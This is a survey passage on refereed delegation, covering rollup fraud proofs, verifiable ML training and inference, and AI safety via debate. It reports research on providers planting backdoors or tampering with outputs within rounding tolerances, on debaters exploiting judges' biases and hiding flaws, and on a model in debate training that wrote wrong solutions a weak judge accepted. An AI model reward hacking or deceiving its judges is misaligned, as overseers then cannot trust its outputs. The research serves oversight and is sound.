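### Why the absence of theft is hard to interpret

No one is known to have stolen funds from a large optimistic rollup through a false state claim. This is fairly good evidence that no such theft occurred, since the rollups publish their data and anyone can recompute the states they posted, but it is much weaker evidence that fraud proofs prevented theft.

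Optimism's early years provide a rough comparison. Nobody could have disputed a false state there from December 2021 to June 2024, and no such theft is known from that period either. The operator evidently did not try to steal the deposits, whether out of honesty, concern for its reputation or fear of prosecution, and those reasons still applied after the dispute game opened.

The record of open challenges is also short. By early December 2026, anyone had been able to challenge for about 2.4 years on OP Mainnet and 1.8 on Arbitrum One, plus 1.6 years on Base before it changed systems. If thefts occurred at random at a constant rate, seeing none in these 5.8 combined years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one theft per network every two years. That is a very loose limit for networks that hold billions of dollars.

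In the incidents so far, people appear to have been an important part of the protection. In August 2024 the Foundation intervened before anyone had used the flaws, so the game never faced an attack on them. Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* says that its approach assumes "that bugs in the fault proof system do exist". To exploit a flaw at the bottom of the game, an attacker needs about 300 ETH in bonds and must expect the Guardian to cancel the game. Because the bonds and the Guardian both deter attackers, the record does not show how much each contributes.

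The evidence for the game itself would be much better if an unconnected challenger defeated a false claim on a large rollup without help from a council. Cartesi invites such attacks with a bounty, but in May 2026 the rollup held only about $2,000, too little to attract many skilled attackers.

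## Machine learning: disputes over training and inference

Many users of neural networks rent computing power from strangers, as the client does in the original setting of refereed delegation. Training a network means adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over many steps. Running the trained network on an input is called *inference*. The client sees only the finished model or the answer. A provider can save money by stopping the training early or by answering with a smaller model than the client paid for. A malicious provider can also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

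Validity proofs still require too much computation for most of this work. According to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), they take at least 10,000 times the original computation, and proving one training step of a network with 125 million parameters takes about 15 minutes. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) has since applied proofs to a model with 70 billion parameters, but it proves only a sample of that model's computation. Its test of full coverage used the much smaller TinyLlama.

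Refereed delegation avoids this overhead, but the tools built for rollups are poorly suited to neural networks. Machines like Cannon execute one instruction after another, while a network consists mostly of large matrix multiplications that graphics processors (GPUs) spread over thousands of parallel units. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing dispute machines cannot step through GPU code. The computations are also far too large for layer 1. According to *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 integer matrices on Ethereum would take over 3 billion gas. That would fill 50 blocks at today's limit. Two GPUs can also give different results for the same computation, even when both parties are honest.

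### One sum, two answers

Networks mostly use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Near 100 million it can represent only multiples of 8, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000, and the order of a sum matters:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Each operation follows the standard, but a GPU divides a long sum among many threads and combines the pieces in an order that depends on the chip, the software and sometimes the timing. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four products that add up to 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020, and its L40S returns 0.

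If rounding makes two honest servers' results differ, the bisection game ends at a step that both ran correctly, and the referee rejects at least one of the servers. Users can also see the difference. According to *LLM-42* (2026), rounding rarely changes the next *token* (a word or part of one) that a language model produces, but once one token changes, the rest of the text diverges.

### Verde: first the training step, then the operator

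Verde keeps the exact comparison of hashes and makes honest machines produce identical results. Two servers train the same network from the same starting parameters and data. The referee, who may be the client, has the model's description and the data but cannot train the network.

In the first phase, the referee finds the disputed training step. The state consists of the parameters and the running totals that the training method keeps for each of them. Hashing it takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters, so the servers save checkpoints at intervals instead of after every step. In a run of 8,000 steps, for example, they might save 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the servers differ. The servers rerun the 400 steps before it with a checkpoint every 20 steps, then rerun the 20 steps before the first difference with a checkpoint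 after each one. Over the three rounds, each server repeats only 420 steps, about 5% of the run. With 100 checkpoints per round, the share falls to about 1%, but storage for the 8-billion-parameter model rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

One training step is still too much computation for the referee, so the second phase searches the step's *computation graph*, which lists its operators, such as matrix multiplications, and shows which results feed into which. The graph covers the model's prediction, the calculation of how to adjust each parameter, and the adjustment itself. For each operator, the servers hash a record of its type, its connections, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. These hashed records are the leaves of the Merkle tree whose root served as the commitment in the first phase, so a server cannot switch to different records in the second.

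The referee opens the first record on which the servers differ:

- If the operator or its connections differ, the referee compares them with the model's description.
- If an input differs, the referee traces it to its source. For an input from the last checkpoint, only the honest server can supply a valid Merkle proof. For an input from an earlier operator, both servers have already accepted that operator's record.
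- If only an output differs, the referee runs the operator.

The referee has to do some of the network's arithmetic only in an output dispute. Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. A modest computer is better suited to this than a smart contract, since Ethereum has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

### Making every machine round the same way

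Verde's library, *RepOps* (Reproducible Operators), fixes the order of additions. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum. RepOps lets the GPU work on many entries at once but adds up the terms of each entry in one prescribed order. The table shows how much longer this took than the standard software, PyTorch:

| Model | Parameters | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | T4 | 74% | 258% |
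| DistilBERT | 66 million | A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | 1 billion | A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | 8 billion | A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Training Llama-1B on two A100 servers would therefore take about 3.3 times as much computation as one ordinary run, far less than generating a validity proof would take. But these tests used 32-bit numbers and a single GPU at a time, while developers train large models on many GPUs and at lower precision.

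Gensyn, the company behind Verde, has since extended RepOps to a whole cluster. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 GPUs, mostly using 8-bit arithmetic. The run took 27.8 days and 80,957 steps, and they published a hash for each step. Anyone can replay a step on one machine, including an Apple computer, and should get the same bits. Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with PyTorch, depending on the number of GPUs, not counting the time for hashing.

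A fixed order is not always enough, because at very low precision different manufacturers' chips round intermediate results differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the rounding. If every partial total fits into 24 binary digits, the sum is exact in any order. (The number 100,000,001 needs 27, so it would be rounded.) If a quick check cannot confirm that a result is exact, the software computes it by a slower exact method. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained for 200 steps, came out identical on AMD and Nvidia chips. For larger inputs on AMD chips, the method made each step take 12% to 60% longer.

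Hawkeye has the checker imitate the GPU, so the servers' software doesn't have to change. Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's matrix units order and round their sums, and reproduced products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices bit for bit on a CPU. The checker must know which type of GPU the server used. Two honest servers with different types would still disagree, so in a refereed dispute the client would have to prescribe one.

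### opML: two searches, one instruction

opML keeps the smart contract as referee and narrows a dispute to one machine instruction. It avoids rounding differences with fixed-point numbers, which cost a little accuracy, or with software that performs floating-point arithmetic the same way everywhere. Its developers compile each program twice, once for fast execution on normal hardware and once for a MIPS machine whose steps a contract can check.

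The MIPS machine can hold at most 4 GB, but a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters takes about 26 GB, and the machine cannot use a GPU. Conway and colleagues therefore split the dispute into phases. In the first, the two sides bisect over the nodes of the computation graph, which they compute at normal speed. They then run only the disputed node in the MIPS machine, which loads parts of the model as needed, and bisect over the machine's instructions. A validity proof connects the phases by showing that the machine starts from the state both sides accepted.

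Suppose a model has 1,000 nodes of a billion instructions each. The two searches take about 10 and 30 rounds. A single search through all trillion instructions would also take about 40 rounds, but with two searches the sides emulate only a billion instructions.

opML has some of the problems of early rollups. Its disputes run one after another, which leaves it open to delay attacks. Conway and colleagues also adopt Mamageishvili and Felten's attention test to keep verifiers working. In their example, an inference costs $0.001 and the test adds $0.002, so keeping one verifier attentive costs twice as much as the inference itself. *EigenAI* (2026) also relies on deterministic inference, but settles a challenge by repeating the inference instead of searching for one step.

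### Accepting results within a tolerance

TAO lets every server use its normal GPU software and accepts small differences in the results. Before anyone uses a model, its owner runs it on several types of GPU and records how much each operator's results differ. The owner triples these differences to set the thresholds for accepting a result, and commits to the thresholds along with the model.

A challenger whose own result differs by more than the threshold can open a dispute. The proposer divides the graph into parts, and the challenger names the first part whose output differs by too much. They repeat this until one operator remains. With two parts per round, disputes over four models took 11 to 13 rounds and used about 2 million gas. In normal operation, TAO's settings slowed Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, by 0.3%.

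The last operator has no single correct output, so TAO needs another way to judge it. The first check uses a mathematical limit on rounding error. For a sum of *n* numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about

(*n* − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of the numbers' absolute values).

For the three numbers in the earlier example, this limit is 2 × 2⁻²⁴ × 200,000,001, or about 24. The true answer is 1, so a server that answered 20 would pass. TAO normally uses a limit that treats rounding errors as random and grows with √*n* instead of *n*, so it is much tighter for long sums. Even so, measured errors in language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

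If an output passes this check but exceeds the measured threshold, a committee reruns the operator and votes. The measured threshold is much stricter than the mathematical limit, but enforcing it requires an honest majority on the committee. One honest challenger can still start the dispute but cannot win it alone, so TAO loses the main advantage of refereed delegation when the mathematical limit is too loose.

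### What an attacker can do inside the tolerance

A server that stays within the tolerance at every operator cannot lose a dispute, so the question is whether it can still change the answer. Yao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the model and all the limits. The attacker adds a tiny error to the output of many operators and adjusts these errors step by step to raise the score of a chosen wrong answer. The table shows how often this succeeded, with ranges for targets that were closer to or further from the model's original choice:

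| Model | Worst-case limit | Limit for random errors | Measured thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text) | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B (text) | 6.4–12.6% | 0.6–2.4% | 0% |

The measured thresholds still stopped every attack when loosened threefold, and 1,000 honest runs caused no false disputes. This is good evidence that the thresholds resist one method of attack, but a better search for attacks might succeed.

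The result also depends on precision. TAO's tests used 32-bit numbers, but many large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in bfloat16 the changes needed to alter a model's output are often no larger than normal rounding differences, so no threshold can reliably separate tampering from rounding. With 32-bit numbers, the changes needed were much larger than the rounding differences. An attacker would have to find the right changes while the user waits for an answer, which Jin and colleagues consider a practical obstacle but not a guarantee against attack. Poisoning a model's parameters during training required changes far larger than the rounding error, even in bfloat16.

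If a language model's two best tokens have almost the same score, a server could choose whichever it prefers and stay within the tolerance, without any elaborate search. The rest of the text would then depend on that choice. Yao and colleagues suggest committing to a tie-break rule in advance.

They also argue that a targeted attack would be unprofitable because it costs more than the fee for the job, but they leave out what the attacker gains from the changed answer. If a contract will pay $1 million depending on a model's output, the fee hardly matters. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) avoids the problem by defining any change inside its error budget as noise.

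Providers who cheat to save money are easier to catch, because a cheaper model changes many outputs. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's tokens with those of a trusted run that uses the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, it distinguishes almost perfectly between the promised model and a version compressed to 4 bits.

### Rerunning only a sample

Refereed delegation needs at least two full runs of the computation, which is expensive when a single training run costs millions of dollars. *OVIG* (2026), *SciCheck* (2026) and *ReplayAudit* (2026) instead have the provider commit to checkpoints during training. They then rerun a few randomly chosen segments. SciCheck can choose the segments using the hash of a later block, as Truebit does for its forced errors.

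Sampling is good at catching a provider that skips much of the work but bad at catching a single false step. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of a training record has a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the steps. If one of Open-1B's 80,957 steps were false and auditors replayed 1,000 at random, they would have a 1.2% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will together replay every step, which would take a single GPU of the type the researchers used more than three and a half years. Verde's search finds a false step wherever it is, but it requires another server to have done the whole training.

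### What a correct run certifies

Exact replay certifies that a stated program ran on stated data from a stated starting point, and a tolerance-based check does so only approximately. Neither shows that the model is good or that its answers are true. If a language model gives the wrong date for a battle, an honest server will report that date and win any dispute over it. Likewise, if the agreed training data contains documents that create a backdoor, the backdoored model is the correct result, and Verde would reject a server that left those documents out.

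Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit does not remove a model's biases. The audit does rule out undisclosed training data, so anyone looking for the source of a bias or backdoor can limit the search to the published data and code.

Such checks also require access to the model. Yao and colleagues limit TAO to open models and to cases where authorized checkers can rerun the work. Jin and colleagues keep the parameters secret by rerunning sampled parts in a secure enclave on the provider's side, so the client must trust the enclave. Even with full access, a client who wants to know which of two models is more accurate needs a different protocol, such as the one in *Refereed Learning*.

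## Debate between AI systems: the same structure with a fallible judge

Replaying a computation can show that a language model produced an answer, but not that the answer is right. Developers need to know whether answers are right when they train AI systems. They often reward answers that a human judge approves of, but some answers are too hard for the judge to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of the judge.

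Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, debater A suggests Alaska and debater B suggests Bali. A objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide whether the passport will arrive in time, rather than compare everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali.

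The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test, not as a theorem.

### Matching the parts

Most parts of a refereed dispute have a counterpart in a debate:

| Refereed delegation | Debate |
|---|---|
| A client or smart contract is the referee | A human, or a weaker AI model, is the judge |
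| Two servers run a program | Two AI systems, often copies of one model, answer a question |
| Servers commit to the state at a midpoint | Debaters make claims about parts of the argument |
| The referee runs the last step | The judge decides whether the last claim is true |
| At least one server is honest | Training rewards each debater for exposing the other's errors |

Counting prime numbers shows how close the two can be. Suppose A claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. A must say how many lie in each half of the range, and B picks a half where the count is wrong:

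| Range in dispute | A's counts for the two halves | True counts | B picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

A has ended up claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can check that it is 3 × 5. The same debate about all numbers of up to 200 binary digits takes 200 rounds. Counting the primes among those numbers directly would take around 2¹⁰⁰ steps with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite.

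### Why optimal play reaches PSPACE

A judge that runs in polynomial time can, on its own, answer only questions that are easy to compute. If a debater, A, proposes an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check, the class NP. If a second debater, B, may reply, A wins when it has a statement that convinces the judge whatever B says. If A may then respond, A wins when it has an opening statement such that, for every reply by B, it has a further statement that convinces the judge. Additional rounds extend this alternation.

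Irving and colleagues show that, given a suitable judge, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that such debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could search the tree of all possible debates while storing only one branch at a time. The older refereed games reach the larger class EXP because their servers send private messages, whereas debaters see every message.

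The judge follows only one branch of this tree. That branch is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters play optimally, which in the primes example requires B to know the true counts. The theorem therefore assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, much as the first work on refereed games did.

### Debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) reduced the honest debater's work to little more than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had made a similar change to refereed games, but in this form of debate the computation may also consult human judgement.

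Debate treats human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The program might be a plain-language plan for reviewing research on caffeine and learning, with steps such as "leave out studies with clear methodological flaws". The debaters predict a human's answer at each step, and the judge asks real people only about the disputed step. The algebraic methods for checking a single server don't work with an arbitrary black box, because nobody can write human judgement as a polynomial. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended single-server protocols to some computations that use an oracle.

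The simplest protocol is a bisection game in which A states the machine's configuration at each midpoint and B chooses the half to dispute. For a program of *T* steps, the honest debater does work proportional to *T* log *T*, and the judge consults the oracle a constant number of times. The protocol doesn't use hashes, so the judge has to read whole configurations.

*Cross-examination* reduces how much the judge has to read. A writes out the whole computation, B names one mistaken step, and the judge looks only at that step. The participants can also question separate copies of a debater. Because the copies cannot communicate with each other, it is harder for them to keep a lie consistent.

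People don't always agree, so another protocol treats each human answer as a probability. Suppose A leaves out a caffeine study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If B disputes the prediction, the judge asks a sample of people, and A wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation. The protocol therefore assumes that changing every probability by at most δ changes the final result's probability by less than *K*δ. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with *K*² but not with the length of the computation. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, the judge still needs about 20 million human answers about the disputed step. A better proof might lower this number, but telling apart probabilities that differ by a fraction of a percentage point always takes many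 samples.

After training, users trust A's answer unless B points out a flaw, and no human takes part. This resembles an optimistic rollup. The protocol also requires A to write out an argument complete enough that a human could in principle check all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle answers some questions incorrectly.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debaters could avoid writing out the whole argument by expanding only the disputed part, as in the prime-counting debate. But this allows *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example credited to Barnes.

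Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known efficient method for ordinary computers finds its factors. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. B knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If B picks a range without a factor, A's claim about that range is true, and A wins the rest of the debate honestly.

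In a bisection game over a known program, the honest server can recompute every intermediate state, so it can always identify which half contains an error. A's argument about factors corresponds to a program that tries every possible factor, which neither debater could finish running. A server could finish the fast test. Refereed delegation avoids obfuscated arguments because the client chooses a program that the servers can run, while in a debate the dishonest side may choose how to break up the question.

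### Estimating instead of searching

In prover–estimator debate, A, the *prover*, divides its claim into smaller ones. B, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each is true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. A then chooses a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low and says which. The debate continues with that claim.

Suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. B gives each a 90% chance of being true. If A picks one at random, the claim will probably be true, and B's estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If A hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, B's error shrinks to about one point. A's reward depends on the size of the error it identifies, so hiding the flaw earns very little.

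B could try to abuse this by giving low probabilities to true claims. Each round checks B's estimate for a claim against the one implied by B's new estimates for its parts, and in the last round human judgement decides. If B has lied, it must contradict itself somewhere or contradict the human at the end. The rewards grow each round, so catching B late makes up for A's earlier losses.

An honest A can still lose if small errors about its claims can produce a large error about its conclusion. Suppose a conclusion requires 20 claims to be true, and all of them are. B can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. B then gives each claim a 95% chance of being true, which is wrong by only five percentage points, but is completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol cannot distinguish A's argument from a dishonest one with a single hidden flaw, so it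 rejects both.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its parts can change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρε. The argument from 20 necessary claims has ρ = 20. If a conclusion needs only a majority of studies, and two thirds support it, ρ is about 4 regardless of the number of studies. The protocol needs stability only so that honest provers can win, and it protects against dishonest provers without it. A correct mathematical proof in which every step matters could therefore fail in such a debate, although the debaters could use a proof checker for those steps.

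The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs one with a procedure that requires the true answers. The limit on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each round, and for ten claims this factor is about a billion. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

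*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with a guarantee for every question. A again divides its claim into parts. If B shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, A loses. Otherwise, B picks a part at random to dispute, with probabilities that depend on how much each part matters.

Suppose A claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so A is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If B picks one of the 66 at random, the chance of finding an error is about a quarter. If A had claimed only 50 papers, a single error could change the result, and B would have only a 2% chance of picking it. B could instead object that A's argument is too sensitive to a single error.

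With a chance of one in four at each of five levels, a debate exposes the lie about once in 1,024 times. Repeating it about 4,700 times gives a 99% chance of catching A. That is far fewer debates than the 9.5 billion final claims in a full tree with 99 branches at each level, but more than the single dispute a bisection game needs. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement purely as a black box.

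### Choosing the better of two models

*Refereed Learning* applies the assumption of one honest server to the problem of choosing between two models. The learner wants the model that is right more often, but checking predictions against the truth is expensive. If the models predict how proteins interact, for example, it may require making the proteins in a laboratory and imaging them. Ordinary refereed delegation doesn't solve this problem, because the learner has no known program that outputs the answer.

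Inputs on which the two models agree affect both equally, so only their disagreements matter. These may be too rare to find by random testing. If the models differ on one input in a million, the learner would have to run both about a million times to see one difference. The protocol uses the servers instead:

1. The servers help the learner draw a random sample from the inputs on which the models differ. The learner checks that the sample is fair by having the servers count such inputs in successive halves of the range, much like the debate about primes.
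2. Both servers report the true answer for every input in the sample.
3. If they differ on any of these answers, the learner checks one of the disputed answers itself. It then accepts all the answers of the server that was right.
4. The learner chooses the model that made fewer mistakes on the sample.

The learner needs to check the correct answer for only one input. With high probability, the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. The learner can make ε as small as it likes, but the sample it needs grows with 1/ε². If ε is 0.1 and the better model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chosen one is wrong on at most 1.1%. If some mistakes are worse than others, the factor rises to 3 + ε. With a single server, the learner would have to check the correct answer for almost every possible input to get a comparable guarantee.

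The learner must be able to choose which input to check. If it receives only random examples with their true answers, it needs at least about 1/η of them to come within η of the better model's error rate, or about a million examples when η is one in a million. The same limit applies if it knows how common different inputs are only from the samples it sees.

The main obstacle is the amount of work the servers must do. If each model outputs 1 for a single secret input out of 2⁴⁰, a server that can only run the models may need to try about a trillion inputs to find where they differ. Access to the models' code doesn't remove the problem in general, unless some famously hard computational problems have efficient solutions. Efficient servers are possible in special cases, such as when each model depends on only a few known parts of the input.

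### When the judge gets the last step wrong

Developers can look for errors in a smart contract by comparing it with an emulator, but nobody has a specification of human judgement to test a judge against. Debaters trained to win have a reason to look for the judge's errors.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily style can sway a judge. They had AI systems write 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits, and 369 people each judged one. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case, without inventing any evidence. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

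The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tricks may be smaller. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own. But nobody had trained these debaters against human judges, and such training might produce much more effective tricks.

Debaters can also evade more easily with words than with machine states. A state commitment fixes every bit of memory, while "this study has a clear flaw" can mean one thing early in a debate and another later. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, required each debater to keep to one consistent line of argument. They were concerned that debaters would otherwise exploit ambiguous wording and end up defending the same position in different words. Cross-examination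 could help, since a separate copy of the debater that hasn't seen the rest of the argument can be asked what an earlier claim meant.

### When both debaters make the same mistake

If both debaters make the same mistake, B may raise no objection, just as two servers with the same bug never open a dispute. Copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes. Using models from different companies reduces the overlap, but less than one might hope.

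*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

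Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they individually accept fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and *c* is the correlation between their errors, both accept a fraction

*p*₁*p*₂ + *c* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In tests of 15 models whose verdicts were read from their internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Two models would both accept 4% if their errors were independent, 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26, and 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36. If each model accepted only 10% of false claims, both would accept 4.2% even at the higher correlation. Better debaters would therefore help more than debaters from different families. The measured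 difference between families was smaller than this calculation suggests. On average, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models, pairs from different families both accepted more false claims than pairs from the same family.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", each has accepted a false claim. But if both accept only the false statement, their agreement looks the same as agreement on the truth.

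Adding more models has limited value too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of questions, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model that allowed for correlated errors.

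Refereeing could still do much better than voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and a referee that could reliably settle every dispute would reach that figure, because it needs only one correct participant. But a dispute over a question of law doesn't come down to a machine instruction that the referee can run.

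### What experiments have found

In the 2018 proposal's experiment, two debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The revealed pixels were always genuine, so the judge didn't have to decide whether to believe them.

Results with language have been less consistent. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate has helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, it often did no better with debate than it did alone.

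Carro and colleagues ran five experiments, with 507 people in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. With a single judge per debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve in a comparison where one AI system argued for one answer. The gain is encouraging, but guessing would give 50%, and the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy on related questions that the debate hadn't covered rose by about eight points, but this increase was not statistically significant.

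AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard both the solver and the critic than when it heard only the solver. There was no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a general rule.

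Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit in that study. In a bisection game, the first exchange only establishes that there is a disagreement, and the later rounds are needed to locate it. These experiments mostly test whether a critic helps a judge. They do not test whether debaters can narrow a very long argument to one claim that the judge can settle, which is what the theorems address.

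The theorems also assume that the debaters play well, which training may not teach them to do. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that research on such oversight should therefore centre on learning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with debate on competition-style mathematics problems. The same model learned to write solutions and to criticize them, and a weaker model that did not change during training acted as judge. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

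Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The model learned to deceive an even weaker judge sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this.

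The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, but these limits also leave the critic less room to explain a complicated error.
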